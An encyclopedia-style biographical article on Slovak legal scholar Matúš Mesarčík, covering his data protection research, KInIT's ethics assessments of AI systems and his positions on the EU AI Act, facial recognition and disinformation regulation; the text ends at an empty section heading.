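# Matúš Mesarčík: Slovak lawyer at Comenius University and KInIT

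## Who is Matúš Mesarčík, and how did he become a technology lawyer?

Matúš Mesarčík (born 1991) is a Slovak legal scholar who works on data protection and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at the Faculty of Law of Comenius University in Bratislava and the Ethics and Law Specialist at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent non-profit research institute in the same city. He specialised in personal data while writing his doctorate in administrative law. He was publishing on AI shortly before the EU proposed its first general law on the subject.

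Two EU laws recur in his work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the handling of personal data. Anyone who decides why and how to use such data (a "controller") needs a specific purpose and one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a legal obligation. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans uses with unacceptable risk, allows high-risk systems on the market only if they meet specific requirements, imposes mainly transparency duties where the risk is limited, and leaves minimal-risk systems largely alone. The two laws overlap a good deal. *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain* explains that the GDPR applies whenever an AI system processes personal data, and that most AI systems do. The EU training module *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*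 describes the AI Act as complementing data protection law by addressing risks specific to AI.

His name with academic titles is doc. JUDr. Matúš Mesarčík, PhD., LL.M. "JUDr." means doctor of laws. Slovak law graduates earn it through a further examination and thesis after the master's degree, but it is not a research doctorate. "Doc." stands for *docent*, the Slovak associate professor, which requires a habilitation, the qualification above the PhD.

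### Studies and posts

The dates come from Comenius University Bratislava's *Research/art/teacher profile of a person*, last updated on 6 February 2026. Mesarčík completed his first law degree at Comenius in 2014. The profile lists his second degree under both Comenius and Tilburg University in the Netherlands, with the years 2016/2017, which most likely means a Slovak master's degree in 2016 and Tilburg's LL.M. in Law and Technology in 2017. He completed his doctorate at Comenius in 2020, was an assistant professor there from 2020 to 2024, and has been an associate professor since his habilitation in 2025. He is also deputy director of the faculty's Institute of Information Technology Law and Intellectual Property Law, according to ITAPA's *Matúš Mesarčík*, a speaker biography from a Slovak conference on digitalisation. KInIT's *Matúš Mesarčík* says he has also worked as a privacy consultant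 at a law firm, but gives no dates.

Mesarčík's doctorate and habilitation are both in administrative law, the law of public authorities. His colleague and frequent co-author Jozef Andraško took the same route into technology law, with a doctorate in 2017 and a habilitation in 2022, according to Comenius University Bratislava's *Research/art/teacher profile of a person* for Andraško. The faculty now has a doctoral programme in information technology law, and both men teach in it.

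As a doctoral student, Mesarčík worked at the Department of Administrative and Environmental Law and the technology law institute at the same time. He gave his dissertation's title as "Dynamics of the notion of personal data in the light of new technologies" in *Review of JUDr. Matúš Mesarčík, LL.M*, a short account of himself on the University of Vienna's website. The subject matters because the GDPR protects only information about people who can be identified, and new technology keeps making identification easier.

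A website's log of its visitors' IP addresses is a good example. Many internet providers give a household a new address from time to time, so the website's operator cannot identify a visitor from the address alone. In *Breyer* (2016), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice of the EU held that such an address is still personal data if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor using information the provider holds. Whether the address is personal data determines whether the operator needs a purpose and a legal ground for keeping the log, has to limit how long it keeps it, and must give visitors a right of access.

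### Public authorities as data controllers

Mesarčík spent the last part of his doctoral studies, from 1 September 2019 to 30 January 2020, as a visiting doctoral candidate at the University of Vienna's Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law, on a grant from the Ryoichi Sasakawa Young Leaders Fellowship Fund. He compared how Austrian and Slovak law assign responsibility when a public authority breaks data protection rules. The comparison is useful in practice because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether, and to what extent, its regulator may fine public bodies.

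Mesarčík (2021) addressed the same question in *The great escape?*, an article in *The Lawyer Quarterly*. He observed that scholars and politicians pay little attention to the liability of public authorities, although these authorities are often controllers themselves. Sokol, Mesarčík and Hučková (2021) also published *Zodpovednosť za a pri spracúvaní osobných údajov pri poskytovaní zdravotnej starostlivosti*, a book on liability for personal data in healthcare, a sector that handles some of the most sensitive data.

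### Open data, school platforms and enforcement

His fullest legal argument from his doctoral years concerns open data, meaning public records that an authority puts online in machine-readable form for anyone to reuse. In *Quo Vadis Open Data?*, Andraško and Mesarčík (2018) took up a problem that had just arisen for Slovak watchdog groups. Two of these groups, the Fair-Play Alliance and Transparency International Slovakia, ran a website where citizens could search and assess state contracts. Such records often name people. Slovakia's 2013 data protection act let a controller process personal data without consent if someone had already lawfully published them, and NGOs relied on this widely. The 2018 act, passed to accompany the GDPR, dropped the clause, which raised the question of whether private bodies could still reuse such data.

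The paper also examines the remaining legal routes. The GDPR lets a controller use data for a new purpose without a new legal ground if that purpose is compatible with the original one. According to the paper, compiling a profile of an official from published asset declarations might pass that test, whereas a car dealer who used officials' tax data to send advertisements would probably fail it. But the paper treats compatibility as a poor basis for outsiders, who have to keep closely to a purpose that somebody else set. Anonymising the records would defeat the point of publishing them. Public interest does not fit well as a legal ground either, because it needs a statute behind it and many watchdog NGOs have none.

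That left legitimate interest, under which a controller weighs its own aim against the rights of the people concerned. Andraško and Mesarčík found that the balance favoured the watchdogs, because the data are already public and officials can reasonably expect others to reuse them for the same purpose. The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, had given the example of an NGO that republishes MPs' expenses, and had approved of it as long as the NGO was accurate and took proper safeguards.

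The argument for the watchdogs' interest looks weak where it relies partly on the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because the quoted wording covers only the EU's own institutions, not Slovak ministries. The conclusion still holds, since the argument also relies on the wider community's interest in open government.

They also suggested using an exception in the 2018 Slovak act for informing the public through mass media. Mesarčík translated the clause for the article. It is uncertain whether a watchdog's website counts as mass media, and they said only that this reading was arguable. Even with a sound legal ground, a small NGO would have to keep checking its source for corrections. It would also have to inform the people whose data it reuses, unless that took disproportionate effort. The authors thought a new statutory exception for data already published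 might still be the best answer.

In a later article, *Why are you offline?*, Nevická and Mesarčík (2022) examined what happened to Roma pupils when Slovak schools moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic. To protect children, the GDPR requires a parent to give or approve consent for a child under 16 when an online service relies on consent, though member states can lower that age to as low as 13. Nevická and Mesarčík argued that the Slovak model of online teaching did not take Roma communities into account, that missing digital consent kept Roma pupils off the learning platforms, and that the result was discrimination.

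A Slovak court has since criticised the government over the same period of schooling. According to *Landmark Victory in Digital Divide and Access to Education Case*, by the human rights organisation Poradňa, the court objected that the government had taken no temporary steps to offset the disadvantage of children from marginalised Roma communities, although the law allowed such steps. The court did not dispute that the health measures were necessary. The court's criticism supports what the article says about the harm more than the article's point about consent.

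Mesarčík played a smaller part in "Personal data protection enforcement under GDPR - the Slovak experience", which appeared in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* in 2024. Laura Bachňáková Rózenfeldová was the corresponding author, and Pavol Sokol and Regina Hučková were the other co-authors. Comenius University Bratislava puts Mesarčík's share of the work at 15%, so the article is weak evidence of his own views.

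### From personal data to AI

Mesarčík came to AI through work on self-driving cars and medicine. In 2020, Andraško and Mesarčík published a long article on personal data and cybersecurity in autonomous vehicles, the first in issue 22 of the Czech journal *Revue pro právo a technologie*. That same year, Mesarčík and Zoltán Gyurász published a 100-page book on AI and Slovak healthcare law. Martin Hamřik lists it in the bibliography of *AI & B2C. Umelá inteligencia a ochrana spotrebiteľa* (2026), his book on AI and consumer protection.

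The article that joins the two halves of his career came out on 2 January 2021, less than four months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. With no AI statute to interpret, Andraško, Mesarčík and Hamuľák (2021), in *The regulatory intersections between artificial intelligence, data protection and cyber security*, examined the EU's strategic documents, from the European Parliament's resolution on robotics of February 2017 to the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, and picked out the parts relevant to personal data and cybersecurity.

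The ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group issued in 2019 set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including privacy and data governance, and technical robustness and safety. A data protection lawyer could find familiar material in them. The new element was that the guidelines were not binding, while the GDPR already applied to any AI system that used personal data.

The article is a survey that does not argue for a particular rule, and it ends with recommendations for future research. UNESCO cited it in 2023 in its guide to the ethical impact assessment of AI, according to Comenius University Bratislava's November 2026 entry for Andraško.

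Mesarčík then began to study AI as a subject in its own right. From 2023 to 2025 he was principal investigator of the project "Law and artificial intelligence", listed under SK-NIC, the registry of Slovakia's .sk internet domain. From 21 July to 22 August 2025 he was on a research stay at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the effects of AI across several disciplines.

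### Teaching and textbooks

Mesarčík lectured on data protection and information technology law while he was a doctoral student. By February 2026 he was teaching data protection, cybersecurity law and legal informatics to bachelor's students, information and communication technology law and "AI & Law" to master's students, and the regulation of the EU's digital single market to doctoral students. By then he had supervised 26 defended bachelor's and master's theses and was supervising two doctoral dissertations. The university counted 114 publications and other outputs by him, 20 of them in the Scopus database, and 281 citations of his work, 81 of them in Scopus.

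This teaching draws partly on *Právo informačných a komunikačných technológií*, a 262-page textbook on information and communication technology law that Martin Husovec, Mesarčík and Andraško published in 2020. In a review, Čerňanský (2021) praised its use of court decisions and everyday examples. Each chapter ends with ten discussion questions and has a QR code that links to further material. The last of the seven chapters covers privacy and personal data, from the German state of Hesse's 1970 data protection act to the EU court's *Schrems* judgments on sending data abroad.

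KInIT claims that Mesarčík is the author of Slovakia's first data protection textbook and first AI regulation textbook for university students. The AI textbook is almost certainly *Právo a umelá inteligencia* ("Law and Artificial Intelligence"), a 2024 volume by Mesarčík, Gyurász and colleagues, which his faculty published. The university's repository names seven authors, with Mesarčík first, so "the author" overstates his part. Hamřik's bibliography credits only Mesarčík and Gyurász, and gives the length as 245 pages. Neither source shows whether the book was the first of its kind in Slovakia.

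The data protection claim is harder to check because KInIT gives no title. *Všeobecné nariadenie o ochrane osobných údajov* (Berthoty, Kordík and colleagues, 2018), a 683-page book on the GDPR, has nine authors, including Mesarčík, who has called it a monograph. The 2020 textbook has three authors and covers data protection in one of its seven chapters. Čerňanský called it "one of the first" Slovak publications of its kind, which is a weaker claim about a wider field. ITAPA credits Mesarčík with university textbooks on both subjects but does not call them the first. Without a title and a library record for the data protection textbook, the claim that it was the first is supported only by KInIT's statement.

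## How did he come to KInIT, and what does a lawyer do in its ethics team?

Mesarčík works at KInIT alongside his university post. Mária Bieliková, a computer scientist, had spent decades at a public university and had come to think that public institutions could not fix some of Slovak research's problems from the inside. She and her colleagues founded the institute on 9 September 2020 and opened it on 1 October, according to KInIT's *Annual report 2021* (2023). In KInIT's *Meet Mária Bieliková* (2025), she recalls that the institute could not get public funding at first and that five companies funded its start: Eset, Tatra banka, Innovatrics, Seesame and Softec. Donations supplied almost 94.5% of its income in 2021. By 2025 it could raise nearly two-thirds of its funding from other sources.

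Bieliková chose text processing and environmental modelling as research topics because her colleagues already had skills in them. She added ethics because she had often discussed at the university how much of the humanities belonged in a technical education, and she wanted the new institute to combine the two from the start.

Juraj Podroužek, a philosopher who joined Bieliková while KInIT was still in preparation, describes the early days in KInIT's *Meet Juraj Podroužek*. The plan was for people from the social sciences and humanities to work inside the teams that build AI, and to help researchers and companies apply abstract questions of ethics and regulation in their everyday practice. At first he and Bieliková handled this work largely by themselves while they looked for people who could take on regulation. Mesarčík joined "after some time" and is now the institute's lead on regulation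 and law.

KInIT gives no date for his arrival. He was the first author of its September 2021 position paper on the proposed AI Act (Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues (2021), *Stance on The Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules*), so he had probably joined within a year of the institute's opening. The paper's web page lists him as Ethics and Law Specialist, but KInIT updates job titles on its site, so he may have had a different one in 2021.

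### The people he works with

Podroužek leads the team. According to KInIT's *Juraj Podroužek* (2021), he has a doctorate in philosophy, did research in semantics and analytic philosophy at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, and has been an analyst and manager in IT companies. Bieliková contributes expertise in computer science. She worked at the Slovak University of Technology for more than 30 years and is a former dean of its informatics faculty, according to SAPIE, a Slovak alliance of innovative companies. She also served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines and the list of questions that the KInIT team now uses.

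Adrián Gavorník studied science, technology and society at Maastricht, and KInIT lists his research interests as methods for assessing technology and how AI practitioners deal with ethical issues at work. Sára Soľárová has the same job title as Mesarčík and was first author of the team's article on facial recognition in public spaces. Natália Slosiarová is a lawyer who came to KInIT as an intern. She is now writing a doctorate there under Mesarčík's supervision, according to KInIT's page *Natália Slosiarová*.

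In the team, Mesarčík takes part in assessments of AI systems as well as legal drafting, and he has co-hosted an episode of its podcast with Podroužek. KInIT's *E-tika podcast* summarises the episode, in which they asked an official from Slovakia's digital ministry how a slow legal system can regulate technology whose harms become visible only once it is widely used.

### How an ethics assessment works

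The team starts from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the Commission's expert group published in 2020. ALTAI turns the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines into more than a hundred questions and generates recommendations from the answers. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2022), Gavorník, Podroužek, Mesarčík and three colleagues considered it a suitable core but too vague to act on. One recommendation, to "establish mechanisms to ensure fairness", gives a developer little guidance. The team therefore added its own tools for identifying the people affected, tracing the data and managing the risks.

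An assessment starts with a conversation about what the client will get. Podroužek says the team now puts a lot of energy into this. The facilitators explain that the result may be a register of ethical, social and legal risks, like those companies already keep for security, and that they will not write a code of conduct.

The participants then work out whom the system affects. Users and operators are direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects less directly, are easier to forget. The participants place each group on a grid according to how much the system could help or harm it and how aware the group is of those effects. They also map where the data come from and where they go. Gavorník and colleagues give the example of collecting data from the public internet, which people may have accepted a few years ago and may object to now.

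Most of the discussion takes place in workshops with developers, people who handle sales or deal with users, and sometimes the company's leadership. The early workshops included a good deal of philosophy about concepts such as justice and human dignity. Podroužek says some groups could not take it all in, so the team now explains everything to them through real situations.

Finally the participants enter the risks in a table. They rate each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, name the groups it affects most, and decide whether the maker can act on it directly or can only influence others. Gavorník and colleagues published part of such a table for a facial recognition system:

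| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Maker's role | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People have to identify themselves by face, without exception | 5 | 4 | Influence | Guidelines for the firms that install the system, such as separate entrances for conventional access |
| People do not know why a place uses facial recognition | 4 | 4 | Act | Information before people enter, and an explanation before they opt in |
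| Operators rely too much on the machine | 4 | 3 | Influence | Training on difficult cases, and guidelines on accuracy |

The maker cannot remove the highest-rated risk on its own, because other firms install the system. A best-practice guideline is a rather weak measure against a risk with the maximum likelihood score.

KInIT's *Xolution* describes a full assessment of X-bot, a system that automates business processes. Three KInIT facilitators met seven Xolution staff, from the chief executive to a tester, six times between January and May. The company already had concerns, including that X-bot might stifle competition and that people might lose control of it. The workshops drew attention to further groups, such as users' relatives and the competitors of Xolution's clients. They also identified risks to privacy and the risks of over-reliance on the system, workers losing skills, and "Eliza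 effects", in which people credit a program with human understanding. KInIT advised the company to start with the most imminent risks and to check whether the proposed measures worked.

Mesarčík was also on the project team for another assessment. It covered a tool for detecting sentiment in social media posts, which KInIT's language researchers had built with the PR agency Seesame. According to KInIT's *Seesame*, the workshops produced specific tasks for the product backlog, the developers' list of remaining work. Seesame's Juraj Caránek said the agency now looked beyond the legal aspects of software and considered what a leak of such data could do to people's lives.

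Podroužek reports similar reactions elsewhere. Companies have told him they were changing a process because of a workshop, and one partner called the workshops perhaps its most important event of the year. He cares most about what he calls moral sensitivity, the ability to recognise a moral problem, see whom it affects and ask what to do about it. He thinks this ability lasts after the facilitators have left.

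All of this is testimony from the team and its clients, which is good evidence that the clients found the workshops useful but cannot show whether their products became less harmful. The team recognises part of the problem, and *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment* (Gavorník and Podroužek, 2024) called for consistent ways to measure how assessments affect practitioners' ethical sensitivity.

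### Two assessments that the law requires

Mesarčík's legal argument for this work relies on two assessments in EU law. The GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller describes the processing and its purposes, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people, and sets out measures to address those risks. Where appropriate, it also seeks the views of the people concerned.

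The conformity assessment comes from product law, which requires manufacturers to show that certain products meet EU requirements before selling them. The AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems. In most cases the provider does the assessment itself, and in the rest an outside body has to do it. A provider doing its own assessment verifies its quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy, and confirms that the design and development process matches the documentation.

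Gavorník and colleagues argued that their additions to ALTAI suit both impact assessments and conformity assessments. The map of data flows supplies much of the description an impact assessment needs, and the stakeholder analysis helps show whose views to seek. The risk table covers harms and the measures against them. It also prepares a provider for the conformity assessment, which covers many of the same subjects, including bias, security and human oversight.

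### The defence of ethification

Legal scholars were already debating the spread of ethics into technology law. Van Dijk, Casiraghi and Gutwirth (2021), in *The ‘Ethification’ of ICT Governance*, examined how ethical principles, committees and expert groups had multiplied in EU policy, first in the life sciences and then in digital technology. It considered both benefits and drawbacks, including the possibility that the boundary between ethics and law is blurred in order to claim independence for ethics. Casiraghi (2024), in *The “Ethification” of Artificial Intelligence*, traced the EU's reliance on ethics experts to the 1990s and conflicts over biotechnology.

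Mesarčík, Podroužek and Gavorník (2023) defended ethification in the same journal, *Computer Law & Security Review*, in *On defense of “ethification” of law*. They define ethification as the spread of moral principles and values in legal discourse about research, the governance of innovation, and directly enforceable rules for industry. Comenius University Bratislava attributes half of the article to Mesarčík and a quarter to each co-author, so the article is fairly strong evidence of his views.

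The paper argues that organisations often leave ethics out when they adopt new technology, and lose something useful by doing so. It also argues that an ethics assessment is already in line with what data protection law and the proposed AI Act require. This means that a company can use ethical analysis to help meet its legal duties, not that the law requires a separate ethics assessment. In 2021, Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues had asked for such a requirement, with the assessment of ethical risks as a binding part of the conformity assessment.

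The article's test case is facial recognition, for which both legal assessments would be mandatory. The article applies the team's usual stakeholder analysis, data map and list of risks and measures to the technology, and concludes that ethics adds insights beyond the regulatory requirements. The people who did this analysis already knew the method well, and a less experienced team might find much less.

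Suppose a company builds a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It has a legal ground for using the data, a recruiter confirms every rejection, and the tool selects men and women at the same rate, so the company's legal checklist is complete. But the tool has learned from past hires to mark down anyone who has spent more than a year out of work, including people who were ill or cared for a dying parent. A recruiter in an ethics workshop might notice this at once. The participants could rate the risk 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The company could then remove employment gaps from the ranking and check whether the tool still finds suitable people.

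The same discussion would help the company's lawyers. A long illness can amount to a disability, so marking applicants down for it could be unlawful discrimination, which a careful impact assessment should have caught. This supports the claim that ethics can improve compliance, though part of the benefit may come simply from doing the legal assessment properly.

The workshop's results depend a lot on who attends. If only developers come, perhaps nobody will think of carers. Gavorník and colleagues admit that it is still hard to get the most affected people to take part directly. They also warn against reducing the exercise to procedures and checklists, and want the discussion to continue at every stage of development and use.

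### The objection that ethics is too soft

In *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, Moraes (2026) argues that ethics alone cannot protect fundamental rights. A court or regulator can punish a breach of the law, but a breach of an ethical norm rarely brings anything worse than disapproval. Courts can also settle a dispute for good, while nobody has the authority to choose between conflicting ethical theories. Companies and governments can therefore practise "ethics washing", promoting principles without enforcing them. In the hiring example, the company could record the employment gap in its risk register, accept the risk and change nothing.

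Other legal scholarship also criticizes ethics-based approaches. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) lists four shortcomings of these approaches, drawn from an earlier book by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero: uncertainty, wide variation, dependence on context, and the risk of a "transplant" of ethical values.

The 2023 article replies that ethics should help organisations carry out assessments the law already requires. On this view, the law still applies, and a regulator can still act against a controller that ignores a serious risk to people's rights. Moraes's paper is close to this position. It accepts a complementary role for ethics and counts data protection impact assessments among the legal tools for weighing competing rights. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much ethics adds to a good legal assessment.

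Gavorník and colleagues had already addressed ethics washing in 2022, along with "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks the principles that require the least change. They proposed bringing in outside facilitators and connecting each principle to specific risks and to measures in the system's design. They said these connections could "at least partially" combat both abuses. KInIT's *Two years with E-tika* (2022) also warns that relying on self-regulation may lead to ethics washing.

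KInIT's independence as a facilitator is open to question. Innovatrics and Tatra banka, the clients for its first commercial assessments in 2021, had helped fund its founding, and KInIT's *About us* page now lists an executive of each on its board of trustees. Seesame was another founding backer, and KInIT had helped build the tool that its ethics team assessed. These ties weaken the argument that an outside facilitator guards against ethics washing. They do not show that the team was lenient, however, and the published facial recognition table is quite frank.

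The reply also works less well for AI systems that the law regulates lightly. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) points out that most AI systems are not high-risk, and that a legal use of AI can still deserve scrutiny. Seesame's sentiment tool is probably one of these lightly regulated systems. An ethics assessment may be the only broad review such a system ever gets, but no conformity assessment supports it, and apart from its data protection duties, the company alone decides whether to carry out the measures.

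## What has he argued about EU law on AI and online platforms?

Mesarčík took his first detailed position on the AI Act in September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed it. In KInIT's position paper, he and his colleagues welcomed the idea of a general law on AI but raised ten concerns about the draft. The EU later adopted the Act and amended it in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The table compares the paper's main demands with the Act as it stands in December 2026.

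| Demand in 2021 | The Act now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower definition of AI | Covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote | Partly met |
| A binding assessment of ethical risk within the conformity assessment | Mentions the EU's ethics guidelines only in recitals and in provisions on voluntary codes | Refused |
| High-risk status for deepfakes | Requires labels, and since 2026 bans AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | Partly met |
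| High-risk status for attention-driven systems that spread disinformation | Does not list them as high-risk | Refused |
| Regulation of remote biometrics instead of a general ban | Bans real-time police use in public, with exceptions, and treats most other uses as high-risk | Met |
| Stronger EU oversight | Gives the Commission's AI Office powers over general-purpose models and, since 2026, over AI built into the largest platforms | Partly met |
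| Fines for public authorities too | Lets each member state decide | Refused |

A match does not mean KInIT caused the change. Governments, companies and campaigners pressed for many of the same things, and on biometrics the paper mostly defended what the Commission had already proposed.

Many of the Act's duties have also not started yet. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that they delay the duties for many high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

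### The definition of AI and the ethics assessment

The Commission's proposal defined AI as software "developed with" any technique on a list that ran from machine learning to ordinary statistics. Mesarčík and colleagues thought this would cover many programs that didn't need regulating. They wanted the definition to require that the software itself contain one of the techniques, influence the outputs, and show some sign of intelligent behaviour, such as learning or adapting.

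A heating controller with fixed settings that an engineer once worked out statistically would have counted as an AI system under the Commission's wording but not under KInIT's. The engineer used a technique on the Commission's list, but the controller does no analysis of its own. The final Act drops the list and would probably leave the controller out too. But under the Act an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adapting is not required, though it might have been under KInIT's version.

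The EU did not accept the binding ethics assessment, which matters most for the team's own work. Its nearest equivalent in the Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must carry it out before they first use certain high-risk systems, but an ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to. KInIT wanted the maker of a system to assess its ethics more broadly, whereas this assessment is the job of the organisation using the system and covers only legal rights.

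EDRi notes that the 2026 amendments kept this assessment despite pressure to weaken or remove it. When completing it, organisations may still refer to their data protection impact assessment, which EDRi worries could narrow the assessment to data protection risks.

### Deepfakes, oversight and fines

The Commission proposed to deal with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels. Drawing on psychology, Mesarčík and colleagues doubted that labels would work. People tend to believe information they recognise, even after fact-checkers have disputed it, and they favour information that is easy to process. A realistic video of a familiar politician is both recognisable and easy to process, so viewers may believe it despite the label. They also asked for rules on machine-written text, which the draft's labelling duty did not cover.

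The final Act still relies on labels. It does extend them to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The law is now stricter than KInIT asked for on this one use, which the paper had named among the harms of deepfakes, but it requires only a label for political deepfakes.

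High-risk status would probably not have done much more against political deepfakes. That status mainly imposes duties on the company that makes a system, before the system goes on sale, and someone who wants to deceive voters can still misuse an image generator that has passed every check.

KInIT feared that some member states would lack the money and staff to supervise large systems, especially the algorithms of international social networks. It wanted an EU body to guide national authorities and hear appeals in cases about such systems. The AI Office does not hear appeals, but the political agreement of May 2026 strengthened its powers over AI embedded in very large platforms and search engines, according to *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation and ban 'nudification' apps to protect citizens*. This is close to the case KInIT had in mind.

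The demand for fines continues Mesarčík's earlier work on public authorities. The paper cited research showing that 21 member states had used the GDPR's option to exclude or alter fines for public bodies, and KInIT expected the same under the AI Act. Mesarčík and his co-authors argued that public services can do more harm to people's rights because citizens depend on them, and that taxpayers are entitled to know when an authority breaks the law. The usual objection is that a fine on a ministry only moves public money from one budget to another. The taxpayers' right to know does not fully answer this objection, since a regulator could publish the violation without imposing a fine.

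Some of the smaller demands were more successful. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the banned practices, as the paper had recommended. The paper also called for some duties to cover AI systems already in use. The Act still exempts most older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. The 2026 delay probably widens this exemption, because providers have more time to sell systems before the duties start.

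### The case against a blanket ban on facial recognition

In June 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called for a general ban on AI that recognises people's faces or other features in publicly accessible spaces. They argued that such systems would end anonymity in public and would scan very large numbers of people to find a few. Campaigners, including EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, also wanted a ban because they feared that people who expect cameras to identify them would stay away from protests, and they did not believe any safeguard could fully remove the danger.

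In *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces* (Soľárová, Podroužek et al., 2022), Mesarčík and four co-authors argued against a blanket ban. Comenius University Bratislava credits each of the five with a fifth of the work. In their view, lawmakers should prohibit a technology only when no countermeasure can balance its risks. To test whether facial recognition meets that condition, they compared four uses: identity checks at airports, entry to office buildings, entry to stadiums, and the monitoring of passers-by on open streets.

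People at an airport already expect identity checks. The operator can put up notices, offer an equally good human check, and delete the data after take-off. An office can provide a separate entrance and erase the scans of people it turns away. A stadium's operator knows roughly how many people will come, and staff can review any match the system finds before refusing someone entry. The authors rated the main countermeasures good in all three places.

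They rated them as poor on open streets, where nobody can provide a separate entrance and it is hard to warn passers-by before a camera scans them. The article also cites figures from Cologne, where cameras recorded thousands of people a day and less than 0.1% of the material had any value as evidence. They therefore proposed that the law distinguish "semi-open" public spaces, where some control of access is normal, from open ones.

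The two sides agree more than the title suggests. The article concedes most of the argument about streets and squares, where the fear for protest is greatest, and the main dispute is about places with controlled entry. Offices and airports are fairly easy cases, as long as people have a real alternative to facial recognition. The stadium is harder because the purpose there is to keep out people on a blacklist, and a banned fan will choose the entrance without cameras. If staff check identity cards at that entrance, the stadium could perhaps do the same at every gate and manage without facial recognition. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they did not test the countermeasures at any real site.

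The article discloses KInIT's tie to Innovatrics, which develops facial recognition. A general ban could have hurt the company, but readers can assess the argument without trusting the authors.

The final Act has no blanket ban. Zulehner (2024) finds that it puts most facial recognition in the high-risk category. But the EU did not adopt the distinction between open and semi-open spaces. Under the Act, a place can be publicly accessible even if visitors need a ticket, so a stadium counts just as a street does. Offices that only staff and service providers may enter do not count. The Act's most important distinction is whether the police use the system in real time.

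### Disinformation

The position paper called for high-risk status for systems in the "attention economy", in which platforms earn money by holding users' attention for advertisers. It argued, by analogy with biometrics, that the Act should at least regulate such systems as high-risk if it did not ban them.

Mesarčík, Moro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the proposed AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA) would be effective against disinformation on online platforms. KInIT wrote the study, *Analysis of selected regulations proposed by the European Commission and technological solutions*, for Miriam Lexmann, a Slovak member of the European Parliament. It found gaps in both proposals. The draft AI Act neither banned platforms from helping disinformation spread nor listed their systems as high-risk. Most of the DSA's duties concerned illegal content, but disinformation is often legal.

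The study recommended indirect rules against false stories, such as labels on unverified content and limits on micro-targeting in political advertising. It also proposed that recommendations based on a user's behaviour stay off until the user turns them on. It did not propose making false stories illegal, because that would threaten free expression and give platforms too much power.

The Parliament voted in 2023 to list the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final AI Act leaves them out. The DSA covers them instead, requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society and to offer at least one way of recommending content without profiling. Platforms may still make the profiled version the default, so users have to find and choose the other setting. The AI Act also leaves platforms' liability for other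 people's content to the DSA, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this provision in the amended text.

Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2025) returned to the subject in *Regulating AI for a truthful tomorrow*, after the AI Act became law. They reviewed the literature on how people use AI to create, spread and counter disinformation, and assessed how far the Act could regulate each use. The Act has no category for disinformation, but several of its rules can apply to it. It requires a label on a deepfake of a politician, treats systems intended to sway voters as high-risk, and bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It could also place duties on the makers of AI tools that help fact-checkers find false claims.

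Comenius University Bratislava attributes half of this article to Mesarčík. It also lists an article on disinformation in the metaverse and the DSA, which he wrote with Tanel Kerikmäe and Ondrej Hamuľák in 2025. His work also includes a monograph on public-law tools against disinformation, meaning the powers of the state and its regulators rather than private lawsuits, but the university does not include it in its selection of his most significant works.

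### Cybersecurity standards for AI products

Michal Rampášek, Mesarčík and Andraško published an article in the April 2025 issue of *Computer Law & Security Review* on how standards and certification affect the cybersecurity of AI products. The three shared the work almost equally. According to Comenius University Bratislava's *Publishing an article in a prestigious foreign journal!* (2024), the article's main finding is that harmonised standards are gaining legal importance in the EU and shape good practice, although companies do not always have to follow them.

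A voluntary standard can have this effect under the AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data to make the system misbehave, but it does not specify which tests are enough. European standards bodies write the technical detail at the Commission's request. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can create a similar presumption. A provider may choose another method but must then show that it is good enough, and a small company will usually find the standard cheaper.

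Later events support the finding. The voluntary standards for high-risk AI were late, and the Commission gave this as a reason when it proposed to postpone the binding duties for high-risk AI.

### Auditing the platforms

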